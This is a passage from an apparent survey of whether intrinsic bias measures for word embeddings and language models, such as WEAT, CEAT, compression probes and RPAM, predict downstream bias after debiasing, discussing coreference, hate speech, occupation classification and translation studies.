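Each scatterplot had fewer than 23 embeddings. With 20 points, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, and an experiment of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.4 more than half the time. A single plot without a visible trend is therefore weak evidence that there is no link. But among 32 plots, one or two would show a significant correlation by chance. The direction of the relationship changed with the task, the embedding and the altering method, which is a stronger argument against WEAT.

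Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. In their view, developers could either find a combination of word lists, embedding, task and method for which WEAT scores predict downstream bias, or test the application directly. They thought the search might take as much work as the direct test.

### Matching the word lists to the task

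Katô and Miyao doubted that WEAT and WinoBias had measured the same bias in this experiment. WEAT test 7 compares maths with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations such as physician and secretary. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had considered WinoBias as close a match to WEAT as possible because both involve careers. But the career words in test 6 are "executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career", and most of these are not job titles.

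Katô and Miyao therefore took their WEAT lists from the downstream tests. For WinoBias, the target words were its stereotypically male and female occupations, and the attribute words were "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words that are unusually common in hateful tweets, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(w) = log₂ [p(w | hateful) / p(w)]

Here p(w | hateful) is the probability that a word from a hateful tweet is w, and p(w) is the average probability over hateful and harmless tweets. They ignored words that occurred in fewer than ten tweets and chose the final lists by hand from the 40 highest-scoring candidates. The hateful words include "evil", "idiot" and "stupid". They found the harmless words and the words for each group in a similar way.

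Each embedding had 45 versions: the original, 20 from text balancing and 24 from Attract-Repel. Half of the altered versions had less bias than the original, and the rest had more. The table gives the rank correlations between WEAT's d and the gaps. The WinoBias rows cover precision, recall and F1, and the last column covers the standard WEAT tests with both embeddings.

| Performance gap | Matched lists, word2vec | Matched lists, fastText | Standard lists |
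|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, Type 1 | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.91 | −0.12 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias, Type 2 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.89 | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Hate speech by gender, precision | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech by gender, recall | 0.33 | 0.21 | −0.15 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech by dialect, precision | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.17 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech by dialect, recall | −0.20 | −0.13 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

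With matched lists, WEAT and WinoBias ranked the embeddings in nearly the same order. This held for both word2vec and fastText, so shared character strings probably do not explain why fastText showed no correlation in the earlier study. Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, the classifier-based measure, correlated less strongly with WinoBias, at 0.56 to 0.67.

With the standard lists, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found a moderate positive correlation for word2vec on WinoBias, but Katô and Miyao found almost none. Katô and Miyao also trained on seven times as much Wikipedia text and used rank correlations. They added only ten neighbours of each listed word instead of 100, so their alterations probably reached fewer occupations.

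### How much the high correlation shows

Katô and Miyao attribute the difference between the matched and standard lists to the words used for measurement. But they also changed the words used to alter the embeddings. When they measured with the standard lists, they had altered the embeddings with an expanded version of those lists, and they did the same with the WinoBias lists. Two of the four possible combinations are therefore missing:

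| Words used to alter the embeddings | Measured with standard lists | Measured with WinoBias lists |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | not tested |
| Expanded WinoBias lists | not tested | 0.83 to 0.91 |

Altering the vectors for words such as "geometry" and "sculpture" may barely change the vectors for "physician" or "secretary". If so, the WinoBias gap would vary mostly by chance, and no score could predict it. Altering the occupation vectors changes both the WEAT score and the vectors that the coreference system uses in the test, so the two measures rise and fall together.

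This finding is still useful because it shows that the coreference system uses the associations between occupations and pronouns, and that WEAT can detect them. It does not show that a matched WEAT would predict the effect of a method that works differently, such as hard debiasing, or that the prediction would hold for occupations outside WinoBias. To find out, an experimenter could use half of the occupations to alter the embeddings, then compute the WEAT score and the performance gap on the other half.

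The overbiased embeddings also raise the correlation. Suppose that every overbiased embedding had a higher WEAT score and a larger gap than every debiased one, but that WEAT had no relation to the gap within either half. The rank correlation would still be 0.75. If the halves did separate this cleanly, the overall correlation r would depend on the average correlation within the halves, h, as follows:

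r = 0.75 + 0.25 × h

Correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 would then correspond to an h of only about 0.3 to 0.6. A developer choosing between two debiased embeddings is comparing them within the lower half, where the score may be much less informative than the headline correlation implies. Katô and Miyao's tables do not give the correlation for the debiased embeddings alone. Overbiasing is a reasonable way to test whether a link exists, because a narrow range of bias can hide one, but the resulting correlation overstates how well the score separates good debiasing methods from mediocre ones.

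A high correlation also doesn't show which WEAT score corresponds to a gap of zero. In Katô and Miyao's word2vec results, an embedding with a matched WEAT score of zero still gave an F1 gap of about 0.1, or 10 points, on Type 1 sentences. The coreference system can learn stereotypes from its own training text, so some bias remains even when WEAT detects none in the embedding. Closing the gap by changing only the embedding would require a WEAT score below zero, which would give the embedding the opposite stereotype. Katô and Miyao warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT.

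Later studies of language models have also tried to make intrinsic and downstream measures comparable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) uses the same measure for the pretrained model and for its answers to prompts, and finds that bias can carry over from one to the other. Hodel and colleagues compared their association measure with a model's own ratings of how pleasant 399 words are, and found a rank correlation of 0.73. Most of those words are unrelated to social groups, so the result supports using the same words in both measures but is not direct evidence about stereotypes.

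### Why hate speech differs

An embedding that associates a group with hateful words should raise the detector's recall for that group and lower its precision. With matched lists, all eight correlations in the hate speech rows have the expected sign. But only one is significant (recall by gender with word2vec, p = 0.021), and the eight are not independent, since precision and recall depend on the same flagged tweets. The link may be real, but it is too weak to be useful, since a rank correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in the ranks.

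Katô and Miyao suggest that the two tasks use word associations differently. In WinoBias, a model must decide which of two occupations a pronoun refers to, so the task tests almost exactly the pairs of words that WEAT compares. Whether a tweet containing "stupid" is hateful depends on the rest of the sentence. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) similarly argues that a language model may contain an association that does not determine its answer, because better evidence is available. However, syntax also provides better evidence in WinoBias's Type 2 sentences, and their gaps correlated with WEAT as strongly as those of Type 1. The availability of better evidence therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since it can shrink a gap without removing the gap's relation to the embedding.

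The matched lists for hate speech are also less convincing than those for WinoBias. The harmless words for the gender test are "thanks", "win", "long", "liked", "top", "star", "national" and a dash. For the dialect test they include "gemini", "virgo" and "playlist". These words were statistically typical of harmless tweets during a few days in 2017, but they don't clearly represent any stereotype. If the lists match the harm poorly, that would weaken the correlation even if the detector relied heavily on the embedding.

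The recall gap also varied little in Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiments, even between embeddings with very different WEAT scores. When a gap barely changes, ordinary variation between training runs accounts for more of the differences, which leaves less for any score to predict.

### Published debiasing methods

Correlation studies alter embeddings in dozens of artificial steps, whereas a developer usually has one embedding before debiasing and one after. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, report both WEAT and WinoBias for such a case. Their method trains a small neural network to re-encode each vector so that it keeps most of its information but agrees with the word's dictionary definition. The results before and after were:

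| Embedding | d, maths and arts | d, science and arts | F1 gap, Type 1 | F1 gap, Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.85 → 0.53 | 1.18 → 0.96 | 20.2 → 18.9 | 6.8 → 6.2 |
| GloVe | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.21 → 1.44 | 19.9 → 17.4 | 13.6 → 12.5 |
| fastText | 1.14 → 0.86 | 1.16 → 0.88 | 18.1 → 18.1 | 8.7 → 6.1 |

For GloVe, both WEAT scores rose while both gaps fell. For fastText, both WEAT scores fell but the Type 1 gap stayed the same. Only word2vec shows the pattern a developer would hope for. But no gap changed by more than 2.6 points, and Kaneko and Bollegala give a single figure for each embedding, so some of these changes may be chance variation between training runs. The table is therefore better evidence that WEAT scores can change without a clear downstream effect than that WEAT scores and downstream bias move in opposite directions.

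*Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared eight versions of GloVe, with larger differences between them. The paper's own method removes a direction related to word frequency before applying hard debiasing. Strong hard debiasing removes the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she". GP-GloVe is meant to keep legitimate gender information.

| Embedding | F1 gap, Type 1 | F1 gap, Type 2 | d, career and family | d, maths and arts | d, science and arts |
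|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 15.2 | 1.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| GN-GloVe | 12.0 | 6.9 | 1.82 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 10.2 | 6.7 | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| GP-GloVe | 20.0 | 8.6 | 1.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GP-GloVe applied to GN-GloVe | 15.0 | 9.2 | 1.80 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Hard debiasing | 19.7 | 2.3 | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Strong hard debiasing | 10.4 | 3.6 | 1.55 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
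| Double-hard debiasing | 7.7 | 0.9 | 1.53 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

GN-GloVe cut the Type 1 gap by more than half, but its WEAT score for maths and arts more than doubled. A developer who relied on that score would have rejected one of the more effective methods. Hard and strong hard debiasing have identical WEAT scores, but their Type 1 gaps are 19.7 and 10.4 points.

Across the eight embeddings, the rank correlations between WEAT scores and the Type 1 gap are 0.58 for career and family, −0.08 for maths and arts, and 0.18 for science and arts. For the Type 2 gap, they are 0.81, 0.52 and 0.67. A rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant with so few embeddings, and several of these are closely related, so even the 0.81 is uncertain. The table gives some evidence that WEAT tracks downstream bias on the easier Type 2 sentences, but almost none for the harder Type 1 sentences.

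The gaps are not very reproducible. Zhao and colleagues reported gaps of 20.5 points for GN-GloVe and 15.7 for hard debiasing. Wang and colleagues trained a system of the same design and found 12.0 and 19.7, which reverses the order. They used the GN-GloVe vectors that Zhao and colleagues had released, so a different embedding cannot explain the change, at least for that method.

The choice of coreference system can matter even more. Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, tested debiased GloVe vectors in a newer system that also uses contextual embeddings. One set was debiased with RAN, a method from *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* that pushes apart words that are close only because of gender. Its WinoBias gap was 0.4 points in the older system but 19.6 in the newer one. For GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate, the gap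 fell from 16.1 to 2.3. A WEAT score depends only on the embedding, so it cannot predict which of two embeddings will be fairer when that depends on the system.

Dawkins also built a test without explicitly gendered words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse, which fits a stereotype about women. Swapping the occupations gives a sentence that contradicts it. The WEAT in this study uses the same words as the test. It measures how much closer the stereotypically female adjectives are to female occupations than to male ones:

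| Embedding | Association | Accuracy gap | Accuracy gap with gender-swapped training text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.064 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.047 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 0.066 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN | 0.040 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP | 0.017 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

With the ordinary training text, the first four embeddings rank in the same order on both measures, but INLP has the weakest association and the largest gap. With the swapped text added, GN-GloVe has the strongest association and the smallest gap. Dawkins concludes that lowering WEAT is neither sufficient nor necessary for reducing this kind of bias. The system's unaltered contextual embeddings may have supplied some of the stereotype, and its accuracy averaged only 56% to 71% on a choice between two occupations, so much of its output was guesswork. Still, matching the words was not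 enough to make WEAT a dependable predictor here.

### Occupation classification

Hard debiasing can even increase downstream bias. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network to predict occupations from the biographies in *Bias in Bios*, using frozen GloVe vectors. They averaged the absolute recall gap between men and women over the 28 occupations. They also trained a separate classifier to predict each person's gender from the network's internal representation of the biography:

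| Input | Occupation accuracy | Average recall gap | Gender classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased GloVe | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Prost and colleagues found that hard debiasing increased the gap by 31%. They did not report WEAT scores, but in Wang and colleagues' comparison, hard debiasing lowered all three gender scores for GloVe. A developer who checked only WEAT would probably have reported an improvement.

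Their explanation is that hard debiasing leaves gendered words such as "she" and "husband" alone and removes the gender component from the roughly 95% of words that are neutral. In ordinary GloVe vectors, the neutral words add noise that partly hides the signal from the gendered words. Suppose a 20-word biography has one gendered word with a projection of 0.6 or −0.6 on the gender direction, and 19 neutral words whose projections vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sign of the average projection would reveal the person's gender about 75% of the time before hard debiasing and every time after it.

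This probably accounts for only part of the increase. The network's attention layer can pick out "she" directly, so the network does not have to average the words, and the gender classifier's accuracy rose by only two points. Prost and colleagues also report only one figure per embedding, without a range over training runs.

Strong debiasing avoids the problem because it also removes the gender component from the gendered words. Together with equalising, this gives "he" and "she" the same vector. Most of the reduction came from equalising, which lowered the gap to 0.080 on its own, whereas projecting every word without equalising raised it to 0.103. However, the embedding can no longer distinguish "he" from "she", which would make it useless for coreference resolution.

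Haghighatkhah and colleagues also reduced the gap in occupation classification by removing gender more thoroughly. With fastText vectors, their summary measure of the recall gaps fell from 0.172 to 0.103 after INLP and to 0.092 after mean projection. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 73.6% after INLP and to 75.6% after mean projection. Projection can therefore make a classifier fairer, but the effect depends on which vectors it edits. A WEAT on neutral target words does not show whether the gendered words still carry a signal that the classifier can use.

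### Machine translation

*Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested hard debiasing, INLP and LEACE in a system that translates from English into German, Hebrew and Russian. These languages mark the gender of a noun such as "doctor", so the translation shows which gender the system chose. The paper measured how often the system kept the right gender in 1,584 sentences that contradict a stereotype, such as one in which "her" refers to a doctor.

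The researchers debiased one set of vectors at a time: those for the English input, those for the words already translated, or those with which the system chooses its next word. Averaged over the three languages, accuracy was 48.1% before debiasing. Afterwards it was:

| Vectors debiased | Hard debiasing | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English input | 49.6% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
| Words already translated | 48.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
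| Choice of next word | 48.0% | 50.7% | 53.8% |

Despite its guarantee against linear probes, LEACE lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in one place and raised it by 5.7 in the others. Hard debiasing helped only on the English input. Predicting these results would have required knowing how the system uses the vectors, even with a perfect measure of the gender information left in them.

The results also depended on which words were debiased. Translation systems split rare words into pieces, and debiasing every piece garbled the translations. Debiasing only the occupations that the system stores as a single piece worked best. With the best settings for each language, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 61.9% in German and from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew, but only from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. The gains were larger in languages where more occupations are stored whole (83% in German, 65% in Hebrew and 59%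 in Russian), though three languages are too few to establish the cause. Because these gains come from the best of several settings, a developer who chooses a setting in advance should expect smaller ones.

For hard debiasing on the English input, the researchers checked the changed translations by hand. Debiasing changed 184 of the 1,584 translations, and 32% of those changes (about 59) corrected the gender of the occupation. The accuracy figures cover only sentences that contradict a stereotype, so they do not show whether the system became worse at translating sentences that fit one. A system that ignored the pronoun and picked a gender at random would score about 50%, which is higher than the original system's average.

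## Testing the same link in language models

In the experiments on static embeddings, researchers could freeze the word vectors, so each system used the same vectors that WEAT had measured. A language model such as BERT instead computes a new vector for a word in every sentence, so the tester has to choose which sentences to use. Developers also usually train the model further for their own task, which changes the vectors after the measurement.

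### From WEAT to SEAT and CEAT

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May et al., 2019) puts the WEAT words into template sentences such as "This is an engineer." Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) computes one vector for each sentence and applies the WEAT formulas to these vectors. The templates have little meaning of their own, so differences between sentences should come from the inserted words. *MABEL* (2022) proposes a debiasing method and evaluates it with SEAT, taking each sentence's vector from a marker that BERT places at the start of its input.

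May and colleagues found many significant associations with their test, SEAT, but some results depended oddly on the particular words and sentences used. They suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for these models. If cosine similarity is a poor measure, they warned, biases found with SEAT might not carry over to applications. This second explanation is plausible because unrelated words have very high cosines in BERT and GPT-2.

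In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), Tan and Celis kept the sentences but used the contextual vector of the inserted word instead of a vector for the whole sentence. They ran 92 tests. Of the 21 that combined identities, such as race and gender, 10% to 71% gave significant positive results, depending on the model.

Guo and Caliskan replaced the templates with real sentences in 2021. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) picks a random sentence for each listed word, takes the word's vector from that sentence, and computes the WEAT effect size d. It then repeats this with new sentences. By default, CEAT draws 10,000 samples from Reddit comments, as *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) describes. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

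CES = Σ vᵢ dᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size in sample i, Vᵢ is the variance within that sample, and τ² is the variance between samples. If the choice of sentences changes d a lot, τ² is much larger than the Vᵢ, so the weights are nearly equal and the CES is close to a plain average.

This solves the problem of choosing one sentence, but it makes the p-value easy to misread. Husse and Spitz explain that CEAT compares the CES with its standard error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error with 10,000 samples is 0.005, so a CES of just 0.01 would be significant. All 10,000 samples use the same short word lists, so a significant result does not show that other words would produce the same result.

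### What fine-tuning adds

Language models first learn to predict missing or upcoming words in a large corpus, a stage called pretraining. To build a classifier, a developer then adds a final layer and trains the model on labelled examples. This second stage, fine-tuning, usually adjusts the whole network, so a CEAT score from before fine-tuning describes vectors that have since changed. A gap in the finished system can come from the pretrained model, the labelled examples or the final layer.

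A doctoral thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, criticises studies that test fairness at only one of these stages. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* points out that earlier studies found little transfer of bias from pretrained models when developers fine-tuned them. It adds that the same may not hold for prompting, which is simpler because the developer gives the model instructions without changing its weights.

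### A comparison of 19 models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested whether CEAT predicts which models are fairer in use. They compared 19 pretrained models, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each social group, CEAT measured whether words for the group were closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. The researchers then took the variance of these scores across groups, which is zero if a model treats all groups alike.

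They measured downstream bias in the same way. They fine-tuned each model to detect toxic comments in two collections of online comments, and compared how often it wrongly flagged harmless ones that mentioned each group. They also had the models complete sentences from Wikipedia, and used other classifiers to rate the toxicity and sentiment of the completions.

Most correlations were weak. Cao and colleagues suspected a mismatch, because CEAT's standard words concern pleasantness and most of the downstream tests concern toxicity. They therefore chose 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words by hand from one of the comment collections and computed CEAT again. The arrows show the change in the correlation:

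| Downstream measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged comments (Jigsaw) | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Wrongly flagged comments (HateXplain) | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity rose, and one stayed the same. This agrees with Katô and Miyao's finding that matched word lists help. But most remained too weak to be useful. With 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant.

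The correlation of 0.91 is too high to be chance, but it rests on only 12 models, because Cao and colleagues left out seven that were unsuited to writing text. Eight are versions of GPT-2 or the similar GPT-Neo, which write from left to right, and four are versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which generate text by filling in blanks. If the two kinds of model differed in both CEAT and toxicity, the correlation would be high even if CEAT could not rank the models within either kind. The same toxicity words gave a correlation of only 0.41 for race, so a match that works for one kind of bias may not work for another.

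Cao and colleagues also found problems in the downstream measures. Some of the sentence openings about religion were toxic, which could make the completions more toxic for certain groups. The results also depended on the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. In a small test with GPT-2, raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of completions with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%.

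### Whether debiasing survives fine-tuning

A correlation across models does not show what happens when someone debiases one of them. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this directly by altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning it. One of their tasks was predicting occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios, with the pronouns removed. They measured bias in the pretrained model by comparing the probabilities it assigned to "she" and "he" in sentences about each occupation. They measured downstream bias by dividing the classifier's recall for women by its recall for men.

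Steed and colleagues debiased the model with SentDebias, which works much like hard debiasing but subtracts the projection on several gender directions. They multiplied the subtracted part by various factors, some negative, so they could strengthen the bias as well as weaken it. Debiasing lowered the pronoun measure as intended, but the fine-tuned classifier still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female surgeons. Even at 50 times the normal strength, the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those in the unaltered model.

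They also fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa with random weights, which could not have learned stereotypes from pretraining. Its gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. This means the same occupations had the largest gaps in both models, though the gaps may have differed in size. Most of the pattern must therefore have come from the biographies used for fine-tuning.

In the ordinary model, the pronoun measure correlated with the downstream gaps across occupations at 0.43. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this to a common cause, since both the pretraining text and the biographies reflect which jobs women do. In their regression, a 10% increase in the share of women's biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% increase in the recall ratio. Reducing the pronoun measure by 0.3, about as much as debiasing did for nurses, went with an increase of only 0.5% in that ratio.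 An intrinsic score can therefore rank occupations correctly within one model and still predict the effect of debiasing poorly.

Upstream changes did slightly better on the other task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Adding noise to the word vectors or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias. But the largest biases, such as wrongly flagging comments that contain the word "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew.

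Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different procedure. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while debiasing it, discarded the final layer, and fine-tuned it again on another task without debiasing. For hate speech, the debiasing penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim". For gender, they used adversarial debiasing. The most informative comparison is with a model that learned the same two tasks without any debiasing:

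| Final task and measure | Final task only | Two tasks | Two tasks, debiased on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab, false positive gaps | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront, false positive gaps | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Toxic tweets, accuracy on African American English | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| Coreference, WinoBias gap | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Higher is better only in the third row. In the first two rows, most of the improvement came from the additional task. Debiasing reduced the gaps by only a further 1.8 and 1.4 points, and the standard deviation across runs in the Gab experiment was 3.3. In coreference resolution, the first task made the model more biased, and debiasing removed only part of the increase. Jin and colleagues conclude that the effect of debiasing can transfer, but judging by these figures, the transferred effect seems small and unreliable.

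Debiasing during the final task was more effective for hate speech, reducing the false positive gaps to 4.2 on Gab and 3.8 on Stormfront. It did not help with the toxic tweets, where debiasing on an earlier task worked better.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Steed and colleagues edited word vectors before the model had learned any task, and fine-tuning could bypass the edit. Jin and colleagues changed how the whole network used certain words while it learned a task, often one similar to the final task. They found that a model debiased this way kept giving little weight to words for social groups throughout training on the final task. Neither study used WEAT or CEAT, so they show how far debiasing carries over but not whether either score predicts that carryover.

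### The compression probe

Orgad and colleagues reversed the experiment by debiasing RoBERTa through its fine-tuning data, then checking whether the change was detectable in the model's internal representations. They used CEAT and a probe that measures how easily a classifier can learn to predict gender from the model's vectors.

A probe's accuracy does not show how much training it needed. The compression probe takes this into account by treating the labels as a message to send in as few bits as possible:

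1. Send the gender labels for the first 2% of the examples without compression, at one bit each.
2. Train a linear probe on those examples and use it to predict the next batch, up to 3% of the data. Each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer.
3. Retrain the probe on everything sent so far, predict the next batch, and continue until all the labels have been sent.

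A correct label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. The compression score is

compression = number of labels / total bits

If 1,000 labels take 250 bits, compression is 4. A score of 1 means the probe did no better than guessing, and a lower score means it was often confidently wrong. When gender is easy to read, the probe learns quickly and labels take few bits each from early on, so the score is higher.

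For occupation classification, Orgad and colleagues tried three changes to the biographies. Oversampling repeats some biographies until each occupation has equal numbers of men and women, subsampling reaches the same balance by removing some, and scrubbing deletes names and gendered words. To see whether the model itself had changed, they then froze it and trained a new final layer on the original biographies. The gap correlation below is the correlation between the recall gap in each occupation and its percentage of women:

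| Fine-tuning data | Compression | CEAT | Gap correlation, before → after retraining | Sum of gaps, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 |

Subsampling appeared to be the best method, with a gap correlation of 0.32, but retraining the final layer raised the correlation to 0.70, nearly the level of the original model. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing because the final layer had stopped using gender information that the rest of the model still contained. Anyone who reused the model for another task could bring the bias back without knowing it. Subsampling did somewhat better on the sum of the gaps, where about 40% of the reduction remained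 after retraining.

Compression partly predicted this. After retraining, the four models rank in the same order by compression and by the sum of their gaps. CEAT was nearly the same for three of the models and did not predict it.

But compression did not identify the fairest finished system. Before retraining, the subsampled model had by far the smallest gaps, even though gender was easier to extract from it than from the scrubbed model. Across all training runs, compression explained only 5% of the variance in the sum of the gaps before retraining and 45% afterwards. CEAT explained less than 4% either time. With another language model, DeBERTa, compression explained only 20% after retraining.

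A high compression score also doesn't necessarily indicate stereotypes. RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61, more than the fine-tuned model's 4.12, although it had never learned anything about nurses or surgeons. Most biographies contain "he" or "she", and even an untrained network's vectors carry traces of these words. The score is therefore best for comparing models trained for the same task.

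A probe could still identify gender with 68.8% accuracy after the pronouns were removed, compared with 90.7% before. Among nurses, words such as "midwife" pointed to women and "emergency" and "forces" to men, so some of the remaining signal may reflect differences in the work that men and women do.

In coreference resolution, the probe read the vectors of occupation words in WinoBias sentences with the pronoun hidden, and predicted which gender the stereotype assigns to the occupation. This is closer to measuring a stereotype than detecting "she" in a biography. Orgad and colleagues replaced names in the training text with neutral codes, added a gender-swapped copy of the text, or did both:

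| Fine-tuning text | Compression | CEAT | F1 gap | F1 gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 0.35 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Names replaced | 2.07 | 0.31 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Swapped copy added | 1.50 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.54 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Across the runs, compression explained 82% of the variance in the F1 gap, while CEAT explained 25%. After retraining, compression explained 71% and CEAT explained 0.5%.

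The 82% mostly reflects a difference between two groups of models. Those trained with the swapped copy have low compression and small gaps, and the others have higher values of both. Compression would explain about 79% of the variance even if it were unrelated to the gap among models trained on the same text (calculated from the published averages and standard deviations). So compression detects an intervention that works well, but the result is little evidence of whether it can separate two models with similar training.

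The comparison is also unfair to CEAT. Orgad and colleagues computed compression on the same texts as the downstream test, but they computed CEAT on career words, family words and first names in Reddit comments. They acknowledge that this may explain the difference. They also left out the 5% to 10% of CEAT scores that were not significant. With so many samples, these would be the scores closest to zero. Dropping them narrows the range, which could weaken the correlation. A fairer test would compute CEAT on the WinoBias occupations and pronouns, as Katô and Miyao did for WEAT.

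Steed and colleagues also balanced the biographies, but this hardly changed the pattern of gaps. The most likely reason their result differed is that they had already removed the pronouns. In Orgad and colleagues' experiment, balancing the data could stop the classifier from using "she" as a clue to the occupation. Steed and colleagues' classifier had only subtler clues, which balancing may not neutralise.

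### Probabilities instead of cosines

Much recent work measures associations through the probabilities a model assigns to words, which avoids the problems of cosine similarity. The Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM), which Hodel and colleagues published in July 2026, prompts the model with text such as "These words are associated: man and" and measures how likely it is to continue with "math", "algebra", "poetry" and the other attribute words. It then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, which removes the effect of how likely the model was to produce any of the listed words at all. If "math" has a probability of 0.0004 and "poetry" 0.0001, and there are no other attribute words, they become 0.8 and 0.2.

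RPAM found all ten WEAT associations in GPT-2 and in two versions of Mistral 7B. The Mistral results are better evidence than the GPT-2 result, which is partly due to fitting, because Hodel and colleagues chose the prompt's wording by testing variations on GPT-2 with the same WEAT words and some of the same human ratings.

Hodel and colleagues argue that RPAM also predicts what models write. Their main evidence is its correlation of 0.73 with pleasantness ratings from the chat version of Mistral. But the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with ratings that people gave the same words in a 1986 study, so the published human ratings predicted the model's answers better than RPAM did, even though RPAM is a measurement of the model.

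Two further tests used sentences from film reviews. RPAM's positive and negative labels matched Mistral's own with an F1 score of 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. For a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on such reviews, the score was 0.92.

These results show that RPAM captures something the model uses to rate the pleasantness of words and sentences, but not that a model with a higher RPAM score for race or gender treats people less fairly. Few of the rated words concern social groups, and all the comparisons are between words or sentences within one model. Testing for social bias in use would require comparing several models, or several debiased versions of one, on a task such as screening job applicants. RPAM also needs access to a model's word probabilities, which the developers of some closed models do not provide.

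### Unlearning stereotypes before making decisions

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that changing a model internally can make its decisions fairer. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, they retrained three small open models on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They measured intrinsic bias as the difference between the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and the other one, after rescaling the two to add up to 1.

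Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU) makes the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely. It also penalises the squared difference between their probabilities, and any change in how the model responds to neutral text. Without the penalty on the difference, the probability Gemma 2 gave the stereotyped answer fell from 0.81 to practically zero, which replaced one stereotype with its opposite.

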